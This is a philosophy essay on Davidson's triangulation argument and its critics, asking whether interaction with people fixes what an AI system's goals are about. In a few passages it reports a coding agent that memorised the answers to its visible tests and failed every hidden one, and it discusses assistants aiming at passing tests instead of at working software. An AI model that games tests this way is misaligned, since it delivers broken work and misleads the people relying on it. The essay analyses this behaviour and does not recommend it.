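# Davidson's triangulation argument and whether interaction with people fixes what an AI system's goals are about

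## What it takes for a thought or a goal to be about something

Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher of mind and language, developed the triangulation argument late in his career. He concluded that a creature can have thoughts with a definite subject matter only if it has interacted with another creature while both were responding to the same things around them. On his view, a creature that had always lived alone might approach cows or run from them but could not think about them. Claudine Verheggen and Robert Myers rebuilt the argument in a 2016 book and extended it from beliefs to desires and values. Kirk Ludwig and other philosophers doubt that the argument works.

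The argument is relevant to AI because developers shape AI systems partly through people's reactions to their outputs, and the systems then interact with users constantly. If interaction fixes what a person's thoughts are about, it might also fix what such a system's goals are about.

### Content

The content of a thought is what the thought is about, and it determines what would make the thought true. If someone looks over a gate and believes that there is a cow in the field, the belief is true if a cow is there and false if the animal is a horse or the farmer has put up a painted wooden cow. Davidson, in *Externalisms*, used fake cows to illustrate how much depends on content. An animal that reacts to cows and fake cows alike has not thereby made a mistake, since nothing is wrong with a category that includes both. Two creatures may react to the painted cow in the same way, but only one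 whose thought is about cows, rather than cow-shaped things in general, is mistaken.

Desires have content too. Whether the world fulfils a desire is a matter of fact, just like whether a belief is true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats goals as the counterpart of desires and prefers to speak of goals for AI systems, partly because the word leaves open whether the system has a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the temperature be 70 degrees. A system's goal content is the state of affairs that would satisfy its goal, as opposed to others that usually accompany it.

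Suppose a company trains an assistant to write working software. The company runs automatic tests on each program and has reviewers mark the ones they like. Software that works usually passes the tests and pleases the reviewers, so an assistant that aimed at passing tests, or at approval, would behave during training much like one that aimed at working software. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says more generally that many different motivations lead to behaviour that scores well under reinforcement learning, the kind of training that strengthens whatever earns reward. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. Passing tests and writing working software do diverge in practice. *SpecBench*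 (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was assigned to write a compiler and instead stored the right answers to the tests it could see. Its program failed every hidden test.

### Ignorance and indeterminacy

An observer who cannot say which goal the assistant has may simply not have found the fact that makes its goal, for example, working software. But there may also be no fact that makes one assignment of content right and its rivals wrong. Philosophers call this indeterminacy.

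A lit match held near a thermostat's sensor can turn the heating off in a cold room. Whether the thermostat has made a mistake or achieved its goal depends on whether that goal was a warm room or a warm sensor. An engineer who knows every part of the device can explain exactly why the heating went off and still be unable to say which goal it had. She could point out that the manufacturer meant it to warm rooms, and some theories of content do appeal to design in this way. But that is a fact about the manufacturer, which she could not have learned by inspecting the device.

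If a system's goal is about something definite and we just don't know what, we may be able to find out by running more tests or examining its internal workings. But if what the goal is about is indeterminate, more tests would only produce more behaviour that fits every rival description.

### Semantic externalism

Semantic externalism is the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates this dependence with a mosquito bite. A mark made by a surgeon would not be a mosquito bite, even if no examination of the skin could tell the two apart, because a mosquito bite must be caused by a mosquito.

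Hilary Putnam's "Twin Earth" is the best-known argument that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that its rivers and seas hold XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes just like water but has a different chemical make-up. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Yet a person on Earth who used the word "water" was talking about H2O, Putnam argued, and a physically identical person on Twin Earth was talking about XYZ. In Tyler Burge's social version, a patient says she has arthritis in her thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only joints. Burge argued that if she had grown up with the same body and the same private history in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, the same words would have expressed a different, true belief. These verdicts rest on intuition,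 and many philosophers reject them. In a 2009 survey, 51.1 per cent of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned toward externalism, and 20 per cent endorsed the opposing view, internalism.

Davidson's externalism starts from the simpler idea that what typically causes someone to say "There is a cow" helps determine what the sentence means. Unlike Putnam, he did not think chemical structure had to be what counts. For a given speaker, the meaning of "water" might depend more on the liquid's being odourless and drinkable. In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, Verheggen (2017) reads him as differing from most externalists in holding that the physical surroundings can fix content only with the help of other people. He reached that position through a thought experiment about translation.

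### Radical interpretation

Davidson described the thought experiment of radical interpretation in 1973, adapting an earlier one by his mentor W. V. Quine. An interpreter arrives among people whose language she does not know at all. She has no dictionary or bilingual helper, and she does not know in any detail what these people believe or want. She must work out their meanings, beliefs and desires from how they behave in their surroundings. Davidson assumed that meaning is public, so that it includes only what a well-placed interpreter could in principle learn. Given that assumption, explaining how she could succeed also explains what meaning consists in. Someone who rejects the assumption can accept every step of the procedure and still deny that it shows anything about the nature of meaning.

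Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, sets out the procedure. The interpreter begins with sentences that the speakers hold true. Davidson thought she could tell from behaviour that someone accepts a sentence before she knew what the sentence meant. Next she looks for the circumstances that prompt the acceptance. In Quine's example a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai!" After many such occasions she may reach a generalisation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives in roughly this form:

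> A speaker holds "Gavagai!" true at time *t* if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at *t*.

So far this is only a fact about when people accept a string of sounds. To get from there to meaning, the interpreter relies on the principle of charity, the rule that she must find the speakers largely rational and largely right about their surroundings. If they are mostly right about what is in front of them, then the circumstances in which they accept "Gavagai!" are mostly circumstances in which it is true. That gives her a tentative interpretation:

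> "Gavagai!", spoken at *t*, is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to the speaker at *t*.

She then divides sentences into words, works out what each word contributes, and predicts what the speakers will say in new situations. When a prediction fails, she can change the meaning she gave to a word or conclude that the speaker made a mistake, and she chooses whichever makes better sense of the person as a whole. Changing the beliefs she attributes may require changing the meanings, and vice versa. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, this process continues until the beliefs and meanings reach a kind of equilibrium.

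Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter treats most of a creature's beliefs as true and consistent. If most of them seemed false or inconsistent, the interpreter would have nothing to connect the creature's sounds with. Davidson took this to show that being largely right about one's surroundings is part of what it is to have beliefs and a language at all. Ludwig points out that externalism follows, because an interpreter would have to assign radically different thoughts to a creature with the same internal states in a radically different environment.

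### Why one observation settles so little

Suppose something small runs through the grass at dusk and the speaker says "Gavagai!" The interpreter had a good view and knows it was a rabbit. Perhaps "Gavagai!" means that there is a rabbit, and the speaker believes there is one. Perhaps it means that there is a rat, and the speaker, misled by the poor light, believes there is a rat. Or it might mean only that something furry is about. Each pairing of a meaning with a belief explains the remark equally well. Davidson compared a speaker's acceptance of a sentence to the result of two forces acting together. Someone who sees only the result cannot work out the forces, because many different pairs would have produced it. Charity helps the interpreter by letting her hold belief fixed while she solves for meaning, and later sightings in daylight help her check her solution.

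Goals raise the same difficulty. Chalmers cites a rough principle that a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. We therefore need to know a system's beliefs to infer its desires from its actions. If an AI assistant hands over a program that passes every test and then crashes, the assistant may have been aiming to pass the tests, or it may have been aiming to write working software and taken the test results as proof that it had succeeded.

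Further observation eliminates many rival interpretations, but Davidson agreed with Quine that it would not eliminate all of them. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of a rabbit, so an interpreter who took "Gavagai!" to be about the parts could still fit her theory to the evidence by changing how she interpreted other words. Davidson held that there are no facts about meaning beyond the evidence available to the interpreter, so the surviving theories are all equally correct. He thought this was as harmless as having two temperature scales, since 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 10 degrees Celsius are the same temperature.

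Ludwig is not satisfied with the comparison to temperature. The choice of temperature scale is partly arbitrary because numbers have more structure than temperature does. For the comparison to hold, an interpreter would need a language richer in meaning than the one she is interpreting. But someone whose language is no richer than hers could interpret her language too, and would also find more than one acceptable interpretation. A follower of Davidson could accept that every language has multiple acceptable interpretations, but the comparison to temperature would then no longer explain why this is harmless.

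How much indeterminacy in a goal matters depends on how the possible descriptions of the goal differ. Ludwig gives the example of a dog, Rover, who wags his tail when a car pulls into the drive. We can say Rover thinks his master is home or that he thinks his provider is home, and either description tracks what he does. A coding system's goal might be described as working software or as passing tests, but these often diverge, and people care which one they get. Davidson later added a second creature to help narrow down which cause in the chain leading to a response the response is about, and which feature of that cause it is about.

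### How developers make an assistant

Developers build a current AI assistant in stages, starting with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In preference training, people, or another model standing in for them, judge which of the model's outputs is better, and the developers adjust the weights to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely. For programming, they often add training scored by automatic tests. The weights usually stay fixed after release, and a user's messages affect the model by becoming part of the text from which it produces its next output. Many assistants also have tools. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested could edit files and run commands at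 a terminal. Some assistants also have a memory, meaning that software saves notes from one conversation and feeds them into later ones.

An interpreter of such a system has more evidence than Davidson's interpreter, who had only behaviour. Chalmers describes a "computational" version of the task, in which the interpreter tries to work out the system's beliefs and goals from its structure, weights, internal activity and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. He adds that there is not yet a complete theory of how such facts determine content. We might learn a great deal about a model's goals from full access to its weights, but that access would not by itself show that every question about their content has an answer.

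### What it means for interaction to narrow a goal

Interaction with people might narrow an assistant's goal by causing it to change. Suppose developers notice that their assistant is exploiting the tests it can see, so they add hidden tests and train it further, which changes its goal from a passing score to working software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical parallel in which radiation can cause cancer, but whether a person has cancer depends on the state of their body, regardless of the cause. Similarly, the assistant's new goal could depend entirely on its present internal state, even though training produced it.

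In evidential narrowing, people learn more about a goal without changing it. For example, a user might supply a test that contains an error, so that only a faulty program could pass. If the assistant points out the error and refuses to write code to fit it, the user has some evidence that the assistant was not aiming only for a passing score. On this reading, the assistant had its goal before the conversation started.

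Constitutive narrowing is harder to picture. Suppose nothing about the assistant or its past determines whether its goal is working software or passing tests. A user rejects a program that passes its tests and then crashes, the assistant defends it, and the two argue until they agree on what counts as finished. If interaction narrows goals constitutively, exchanges like this are part of what makes the goal about working software, just as being caused by a mosquito is part of what makes a bite a mosquito bite. The same conversation could also change the goal and give evidence of it, so an experiment in which feedback alters a model's behaviour or reveals its aims does not by itself support the constitutive claim.

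Davidson's claim is the constitutive one. In a passage that Verheggen quotes, he wrote that without a second creature responding to the first, "there can be no answer to ..." of what the first is responding to. He denied that the problem was one of verification. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, likewise takes the argument to concern what it is for people to mean what they do. If Davidson was right, a creature that had always been alone would have no thoughts, so even an observer who knew every physical fact about it would find none.

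## How a second observer is meant to locate the cause of a thought

### The distance problem

On Davidson's externalism, the thought that there is a cow is about cows because cows typically cause it. But the thought has many other causes, including the light that reflects off the cow into the thinker's eyes, the signals in the optic nerves and, further back, the cow's birth and the evolution of cattle. In essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) asked what makes the thought about the cow rather than any of these other causes. Verheggen calls this the distance problem and distinguishes it from the aspect problem of which feature of the cow matters.

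Tyler Burge answered that a thought is about its normal cause. He added that if we chose the light striking the retina instead, we would have to describe the thought's content in a hopelessly complicated way. In "Epistemology Externalized", Davidson asked for whom it would be complicated. All the patterns of light that cows produce have something in common, and the difficulty of describing them, except as the patterns that cows produce, is a fact about people.

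In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson made the problem harder with the example of a dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. We naturally say that the dog is responding to the bell, though it would also salivate if something else made the air near its ears vibrate in the same way, or if someone stimulated the right nerve endings directly. He thought that if we had to pick one cause, the best candidate was the one closest to the behaviour. The right activity in the dog's nerves always makes it salivate, but the bell may not, since a closed door can stop the sound from reaching the dog.

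If the word "cow" were about a pattern of stimulation in the eye, someone who called a painted wooden cow a "cow" would be right, because the painted cow produces that pattern.

As James recounts in *Triangulating Triangulation*, Quine long thought that interpreters should match sentences by the stimulation of people's sensory receptors, while Davidson thought they should match them by the objects people were looking at. Davidson objected that no translator has any idea what is happening at a speaker's nerve endings, or at her own, so translators go by the things around them. He was right about translators, but their practice doesn't explain why a speaker's thoughts are about those things. Davidson's explanation was that a second creature had to be responding to them too.

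### The surveying analogy

A surveyor can measure the distance to a tower without walking to it by sighting it from two points a known distance *b* apart. If her lines of sight make angles α and β with the line joining the points, the tower's distance from that line is:

> *b* sin α sin β / sin(α + β)

If a surveyor sights a tower from two points 100 metres apart, and the angle between her line of sight and the line joining the points is 60 degrees at each, the tower is about 87 metres from that line. A single sighting would have given her only the tower's direction.

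At the end of "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson imagined being bolted to the earth. He would know that an object lay somewhere on a line running out from him, but he could give no content to the question of where on the line it was. He used this image to explain the concept of objectivity, the grasp that things may differ from how one takes them to be, and was not yet trying to locate the cause of a thought. In the analogy, two people's views of the same world corresponded to a surveyor's two sightings, and language to the line between the sighting points. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove the point and was offering an analogy instead of an argument.

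According to James, Davidson returned to triangulation seven years later and described it in far more detail. In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), the lines in the triangle had become lines of causation. Two people each receive stimuli from a particular direction. If we extend lines outwards in those directions, Davidson wrote, the common cause lies where they cross. If each person also notices how the other reacts, each can connect the other's reactions with what he or she is perceiving.

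One surveyor can triangulate alone by walking from one point to the other, but Davidson argued that one animal cannot do the same by walking around the cow. To combine the animal's two encounters with the cow, we have to count what it did each time as the same response. But any two pieces of behaviour are alike in some ways and different in others. He argued that the animal's responses cannot supply the standard for comparing them, so the standard has to come from someone observing the animal.

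### The table and the gazelle

In "The Second Person", a child babbles and happens to make a sound like "table" when a table is in view. A teacher rewards the child, and after some repetition the child says "table" whenever a table is there. For this to work, the child and the teacher must both treat tables as alike, and the teacher must also hear the child's attempts at the word as alike. Davidson drew one line from the child to the table, another from the teacher to the table, and a third between the child and the teacher. He located the stimulus where the first two lines meet. They meet at the table, not at the light entering the child's eyes, because the teacher sees the table by different light.

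The training would fail if the child and the teacher grouped things very differently. A child who naturally grouped tables with anything to the left of a door would say "table" at moments that seemed random to the teacher, and the teacher would have nothing consistent to reward. Davidson concluded that a speaker needs the company of sufficiently similar creatures.

The teacher already has a language and knows what a table is, so we cannot learn from this example what two creatures could achieve without language. Davidson therefore turned to lionesses. When he sees a lioness stalking a gazelle, he can describe her as responding to the gazelle because she changes course to intercept it and it changes course to get away. But he has picked out the gazelle because it caught his own attention. If another lioness joins the hunt, he can match the two lionesses' behavior at the same time and place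 and look for a cause they share. Two creatures looking at a cow, he pointed out, share the cow but not the activity in their brains, the stimulation of their retinas or the photons that reach them.

Davidson also required the two observers to interact. Two surveyors at different stations have to pass a signal between them, and each lioness has to watch the other while both watch the gazelle. This is primitive triangulation, which requires neither language nor thought.

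### What two causal histories have in common

To make the mechanism exact, call an event a causal ancestor of a response if a chain of causes leads from the event to the response. A gazelle turns left, and two lionesses each see it turn and swerve. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be their swerves, and let *A*(*R*₁) and *A*(*R*₂) be the sets of all the causal ancestors of each. The common cause that Davidson is looking for has to be in the overlap:

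> *A*(*R*₁) ∩ *A*(*R*₂)

| Event | In *A*(*R*₁)? | In *A*(*R*₂)? | In the overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaches the eyes of the lioness who makes *R*₁ | Yes | No | No |
| Light reaches the eyes of the lioness who makes *R*₂ | No | Yes | No |
| The gazelle turns left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A noise startles the gazelle into turning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gazelle is born | Yes | Yes | Yes |

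The overlap leaves out what happened in only one animal's eyes and nerves, as Davidson wanted, but it includes the noise and the gazelle's birth. Any other example would have the same result, because if an event is in the overlap, all of its causal ancestors are too. If a chain of causes leads from the noise to the gazelle's turn, and further chains lead from the turn to both swerves, then a chain leads from the noise to both swerves. Two causal histories, traced backwards, therefore go on sharing events after they meet, whereas a surveyor's two lines of sight cross at a single point.

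The lionesses are also required to watch each other. If light from the gazelle makes one lioness swerve, and the other sees her swerve and changes course, then the light that reached the first lioness's eyes helped cause both movements, so it is in the overlap after all. Davidson could exclude it by ignoring any causal chain that runs through the other animal, but this would not exclude the noise or the birth.

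### Ludwig's television

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, makes the objection with two people who make the same exclamation while watching the television news. Suppose the news is about a flood and both say "What a flood!" Light from the screen caused both exclamations, and so did every earlier step in the chain. In an old television, a beam of electrons made the screen glow, and the signal controlling the beam came by radio or cable from a studio that had received pictures from the flooded town. Ludwig chose television because people built the chain and can easily trace it, but he thinks that every shared response has many shared causes. Davidson had cited the causes that all cows have in common to show that a lone creature's responses were ambiguous, but two people looking at a cow also share those causes.

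Ludwig makes the general point using an event's past light cone, all the places and times from which light could have reached the event. Since no influence travels faster than light, nothing outside the cone can have contributed to the event. We can trace many lines of influence inside the cone, depending on which conditions we treat as background. We might trace the exclamations back through the studio to the flood, or through the television's power supply to a power station. Two people on the same sofa have almost exactly the same past light cone.

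Choosing the nearest mutual cause, meaning the last thing two causal chains share before they separate, would not repair Davidson's account, because this rule can pick the wrong cause. It correctly picks out the grandparents in the case of the cousins. But the viewers' chains separate at the screen, so the rule would make their exclamations about a glowing screen, when they were talking about a flood. Likewise, if a user and an AI system shared only the text of a chat, the rule would pick out the text. Always going further back wouldn't correct the rule, because if the viewers had said "The picture's gone green", they would have been talking about the screen. The rule also does badly in a field, where the last thing two people's chains share is the lit surface of the cow, since a sufficiently good model cow could have the same surface.

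Looking at many occasions might help. If the viewers also say "What a flood!" when they see one through the window, a flood is always among the causes, but a screen is not. Ludwig doubts that this would leave just one kind of cause. Heavy rain comes before most floods, whether they are on television or outside the window. If nobody exclaims on a very wet day without a flood, we can rule out heavy rain, but not rain heavy enough to cause a flood. Comparing kinds of event also brings back stimulation as a possible cause, which the overlap had removed, because two people standing side by side have similar patterns of light on their retinas, even though neither has the other's.

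### Whether shared instincts can choose

"Flood" seems a natural category, and "rain heavy enough to cause a flood" an artificial one. Davidson did appeal to what comes naturally, writing that people class the appearances of cows together with little or no learning, partly because of how people evolved. Ludwig agrees that people rely on such natural groupings to interpret each other, but he thinks Davidson cannot appeal to them. Davidson aimed to derive what people think from their behaviour and surroundings, without assuming anything about anyone's mind, and what strikes people as similar is a fact about their minds. Ludwig adds that if we are not entitled to use our own categories to interpret one creature, we are not entitled to use them to interpret two.

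James thinks that critics who make the objection from multiple common causes have misread Davidson, because triangulation was not supposed to pick out the cow in preference to the retina. On James's reading, two creatures like us can respond to a common cause only because we are born treating the same outside things as alike. "The Second Person" supports this reading well, since Davidson relies there on the inborn similarities between child and teacher. But in "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), Davidson also wrote that the outside stimulus determines content because "it is the cause that is shared", the claim Ludwig attacks. James's reading also makes it less clear why a second creature is needed to single out the cow as the cause, since a creature that had always been alone could have been born with the same tendency to treat cows as alike.

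### Verheggen's reply

Verheggen writes that the distance problem "is not a problem", since we can rightly describe creatures that have never triangulated as reacting to features of their environment. So she does not defend the claim that it takes two creatures to solve it. In her view, though, a lone creature cannot settle which of those features its responses are about.

Davidson's description of the single lioness gives us some reason to choose the gazelle over its ancestors as the relevant cause, without bringing in another lioness. As the gazelle runs, its image on her retina grows, shrinks and changes shape, but she keeps heading for the gazelle. She turns when it turns, but not when its mother turns on the far side of the plain. This is a weaker reason to choose the gazelle over the images, since a good enough film of a gazelle might fool her. But the images vary so much that it is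 hard to say what they have in common except that gazelles produce them, and that description already refers to gazelles.

If Verheggen is right, Ludwig's television example does little to weaken her version of the argument, because she doesn't rely on a second creature to find the right place in the causal chain. But Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, also raises a wider doubt that still applies to her, which is whether adding another individual could help at all if an individual alone had no thoughts. Verheggen thinks it can, but only if the two can talk to each other.

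Primitive triangulation would still be useful. Some monkeys make different sounds when they see an eagle, a snake or a lion, and monkeys that hear these sounds respond by hiding, running or climbing a tree, even if they have not seen the danger. An animal that connects others' reactions with things it also reacts to has what Davidson called a "double take on the world".

It also gives an animal expectations that can fail. In an example that James quotes from Davidson's late work, two individuals hide behind trees whenever they see a lion, and each comes to associate the other's hiding with lions. One day they both see a lion, but one of them, in poor light, reacts as it would to a gazelle. An onlooker could say that one of them has made a mistake. Davidson was careful not to claim that either of them could think so, only that the idea of a mistake could arise in this sort of situation. The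 onlooker could just as well say that the two individuals had different dispositions.

The lionesses have the same limitation. If they came across a stuffed gazelle, one might charge while the other hung back, and each could notice that the other had reacted differently. But without language they could not ask whether they had been hunting gazelles all along or anything shaped like one.

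## How disagreement is meant to settle which feature of the cause is meant

### The aspect problem

Suppose we know that a child who says "table" is responding to something in the room and not to the light entering its eyes. Every table the child has seen also had a surface, a colour, a shape and a material. Verheggen asks what makes the table, rather than one of these features, the typical cause of the word. This is the aspect problem, and it also arises in training an AI assistant if the programs that work are nearly always the programs that pass the tests.

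Finding a cause outside the speaker's body does not settle which feature of that cause the speaker means. Montminy (2003) points out in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that someone could say "banana" in response to the fruit and still be referring to undetached parts of bananas, much as "Gavagai!" could be about parts of a rabbit. Davidson thought this ambiguity harmless, and Montminy asks why he treated ambiguity in a solitary speaker's words as ruling out thought. One difference is that taking "banana" to be about parts need not change whether any sentence is true. But if "table" might mean "brown", a child who says it of a brown chair is right on one interpretation and wrong on the other.

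We could try to find which feature the child means by comparing cases. Ludwig describes this as applying Mill's methods, John Stuart Mill's rules for finding a cause by checking what is present when an effect occurs and absent when it does not. If the child also says "table" at a white plastic table, we can rule out "brown" and "wooden". If it says nothing at a shelf, we can rule out "flat surface". But any set of causes has endless properties in common, as Davidson said, so some rival features would always remain. We also could not distinguish mistakes from correct uses this way. If the child says "table" at a packing crate in a dim room, it may have made a mistake, or its word may apply to crates too.

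Adding more people would not settle which feature is meant if all they did was react. If a whole family said "table" together, Verheggen would still ask which feature they were all responding to.

She thinks other externalists have overlooked the problem. Putnam held that the liquid around us helps determine what "water" means, but he used the word "liquid" to pick out the cause. We can use words that already have a meaning to explain new ones, but that does not explain how the first words got theirs. Pointing does not explain it either. In an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, someone points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'". A listener might take "two" to be the name of that group of nuts.

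### A speaker who sorts the causes

In her 2020 reply to critics, Verheggen set out the triangulation argument in thirteen steps. Without the steps about distance, it goes roughly like this:

1. What typically causes a person's basic thoughts and utterances helps determine what they are about.
2. Each cause has many features, and its effect on the person does not single out one of them.
3. The person therefore has to help single one out, by sorting causes into those that are alike and those that are not.
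4. To do this she has to distinguish causes that seem alike to her from causes that are alike, so she needs the concept of objectivity.
5. Two people who talk about a shared cause can have that concept, because they can disagree and then settle the disagreement in a way that does not depend on either one's say-so.
6. A solitaire cannot have it, because she would always have the only say.
7. So only someone who has talked with another person about things around them can have a language or thoughts.

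Conversation of this kind is linguistic triangulation, as opposed to the primitive triangulation of the two lionesses.

Ludwig thinks the argument depends on a more basic assumption, that something determines what thoughts are about. Someone might hold that thoughts are just about things, and that nothing more basic explains why. Verheggen has no proof that this is wrong, but she answers that philosophers should not give up on an explanation too soon. She also argues against looking for the explanation inside the thinker's head. A mental picture of a table is also a picture of a brown thing and of a flat surface, so the aspect problem would arise again for the picture. If it takes two people to solve the problem, they can solve it only for things that both can observe, and neither can observe the other's mental pictures.

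Verheggen arrives by elimination at the idea that the speaker must do some of the sorting. She writes that this looks like the only way out, which leaves open that there is another. The obvious candidate is the inborn tendency to group some things together, which Davidson himself relied on. This tendency could explain why a child responds so regularly to tables. But a child who calls a crate a table may be following the same tendency, and we would still need to know whether the child had made a mistake.

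Davidson often said that a creature cannot have concepts without understanding that it might misapply them. On his view, someone who can tell cats from other animals has the concept of a cat only if she can also make sense of believing that something is a cat when it is not. Many commentators found this unpersuasive, and Verheggen agrees that he offered little more than intuition in its support. She gives a reason in her reconstruction. Someone who sorts buttons into jars, and whose only aim is to group the ones that strike her as alike, can never put a button in the wrong jar. If a speaker used the word "table" that way, nothing she called a table could fail to be one, and her word would not mean anything.

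### One person and an empty bush

A person living in complete isolation might regularly find blackberries on a particular bush, then return one day to find none. It is natural to say that she expected berries, found that she was wrong, and so learned that things can differ from how she believes them to be.

Verheggen and Myers discuss this case in a passage of their book that Ludwig quotes. Verheggen denies that the solitaire could learn this from it. To discover a mistake, the solitaire would have to notice that her earlier and present thoughts conflict and then decide which to give up. She might conclude that this is the same bush and the berries have gone, that she walked past the right bush, or that she took a wrong turn. Whichever she chooses will seem right to her, and she has nothing else to go by. Verheggen concludes that the solitaire cannot objectively distinguish correct responses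 from incorrect ones.

The blog essay *Triangulation* (2021) answers by giving the solitaire a map of the wood that marks the distances between trees in paces. Suppose the map puts the fruiting bush thirty paces from an oak. If she is at the right bush, the oak should be thirty paces away, and if she took a wrong turn, it probably won't be. She can settle on one explanation, pace out the distance and find that she was wrong. The result isn't conclusive, because she might have miscounted. But scientists can also explain a failed prediction in more than one way, and we don't conclude that they can't distinguish being right from seeming right.

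A defender of Verheggen could say that the solitaire is free to blame the map and that nobody will object. That is true, but it doesn't make the solitaire right, because her decision doesn't change whether the oak is fifty paces away.

Verheggen's point is more convincing if it is about what the solitaire's conclusion means. Suppose she thinks something that we would like to translate as "This is my bush". She might be thinking of a particular plant, or of any place where she gets berries. So far the two have always coincided. The bare bush may still be hers if she was thinking of the plant, but not if she was thinking of a place with berries. Pacing out the distance to the oak will not show her which she had in mind, and if nothing else about her settles it either, there is no definite thought for the distance to confirm or refute.

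This defence has a problem. Verheggen describes her argument as a reductio, which assumes something in order to show that it leads to a contradiction. She assumes that the solitaire has thoughts, asks whether the solitaire could get the concept of objectivity by disagreeing with herself, and concludes that the solitaire could not and therefore had no thoughts. But the solitaire can test those thoughts against the map if they have definite content, and if they don't, Verheggen hasn't assumed thoughts in the sense that matters.

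### Two people and an empty bush

Now suppose two people have been picking from the bush together. They come to a bare bush. One says it is the same bush and the berries have gone, while the other says it is a different bush because they took a wrong turn. Verheggen thinks this changes the situation completely. Neither can settle the matter just by deciding what to think, because the other still disagrees. They have to reach agreement, or at least agree to disagree, and even to disagree they have to understand each other's claims.

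We can extend the example to show how a dispute might separate two features of a cause. Suppose the first picker finds a thread on a thorn, from a sleeve that the second picker tore there last week. The second picker might say, "You're right, I was wrong about the path." Then both were using "our bush" for a particular plant. Or the second picker might say, "I only meant that this isn't where we get our berries." Then they were using the phrase differently, and they can agree on how to use it from now on. Either way, they have distinguished the plant from the supply of berries, which had always occurred together.

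A few disputes like this could not rule out an endless list of rivals one at a time, and Verheggen does not say that they could. On her view, the two people come to take some feature as the relevant one and agree that the speaker's word is about it. After that, it is no longer up to them when the word applies. They may decide that "blackberry bush" applies to plants of a certain kind, but they could both still be wrong about whether the plant at the end of the path is of that kind.

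This is her answer to the worry that two people who agree have only replaced "seems right to me" with "seems right to us". She adds that the pair could not have reached agreement without first distinguishing, in their disputes, what was the same from what only seemed the same. The dispute also has to be in language. If the solitaire had a dog that pulled towards another bush, she could decide that the dog was wrong or that it had smelled a rabbit, but the dog could not contest either verdict, so she would still be settling the matter by herself.

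### One argument instead of two

Most commentators before Verheggen, including Ludwig, found two separate arguments in Davidson's writings. The argument about the concept of objectivity used the surveying analogy, and the argument about content appealed to common causes.

Both arguments are easy to attack when read separately. Ludwig's television viewers count against the appeal to common causes. And people seem able to acquire the concept of error without talking to anyone. Ludwig's example is someone who relies on a calculation, runs into trouble and goes back over it, as a carpenter might check her arithmetic after finding that her shelf is too short.

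Verheggen combines Davidson's argument about what fixes meaning with his argument about the concept of objectivity. People can settle which feature their words are about only if they have the concept of objectivity, and they get that concept from the same disputes in which they settle it. She admits that Davidson never made this explicit. The concept does not have to come first. She thinks meaning and the concept of objectivity depend on each other, much as someone becomes a buyer at the moment someone else becomes a seller. Sultanescu (2020), in *Introduction*, takes Verheggen to have shown that Davidson had only one argument.

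Ludwig explains how combining the account of content with the account of objectivity helps Verheggen answer critics. If a critic describes another way to learn about error, such as the carpenter's, Verheggen can reply that the carpenter's thoughts about her shelf would have no definite content unless she had already talked with other people. If a critic suggests that creatures might settle the content of their thoughts by reacting together, without language, Verheggen can reply that they would lack the concept of objectivity. Ludwig is not persuaded by the argument, but he thinks Davidson would probably have approved of this reading. Combining the two accounts also gives the argument a new way to fail, because one of its main steps is false if some speakers mean something definite by their words but lack the concept of objectivity.

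### Speakers who may lack the concept

Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" that anyone who speaks a language must also be able to interpret other people by attributing beliefs and desires to them. The philosopher Kristin Andrews replied that some autistic people speak competently but lack the skills they would need to do this, which psychologists call "theory of mind".

*Philosophical Psychology* published three papers on the question in one 2006 issue. Bouma (2006) defended Davidson against Andrews in *Radical Interpretation and High-Functioning Autistic Speakers*. Andrews and Radenovic (2006) responded in *Speaking Without Interpreting* with new clinical evidence about an individual who, they argued, speaks without interpreting. Bouma (2006) argued in reply, in *High-functioning autistic speakers as Davidsonian interpreters*, that this evidence fits better with the conclusion that the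 person does interpret.

Verheggen cites Andrews and Radenovic for the objection that people might not need the concept of objectivity for their words to have definite meanings. Evidence about theory of mind bears on this only indirectly, because a man may find it very hard to work out what other people believe and still realise that he has been waiting on the wrong platform. To refute Verheggen, a critic would need a competent speaker who had no grasp at all of the possibility of being wrong. A speaker who understood his own mistakes but had never recognised that anyone disagreed with him would also be a problem for her, since she holds that people get the concept of objectivity from disagreement.

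She could avoid the objection by letting other people settle what a speaker's words mean. She once considered this view and rejected it, because she thinks speakers themselves have to distinguish correct from incorrect uses.

### What a speaker's past has to include

Verheggen's view allows the two pickers to speak different languages. One could say "bramble" and the other "blackberry bush", as long as each understands what the other means. Davidson counted radical interpretation, in which the two people begin with no common language, as a case of triangulation.

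Davidson therefore disagreed with philosophers who think that a community's usage determines what its members mean. Burge took the patient in his thought experiment to be using "arthritis" in the doctors' sense. Verheggen explains that on Davidson's view only beliefs the patient has can help determine what she means. If she has no belief about the medical definition, that definition does not contribute to the meaning of her word.

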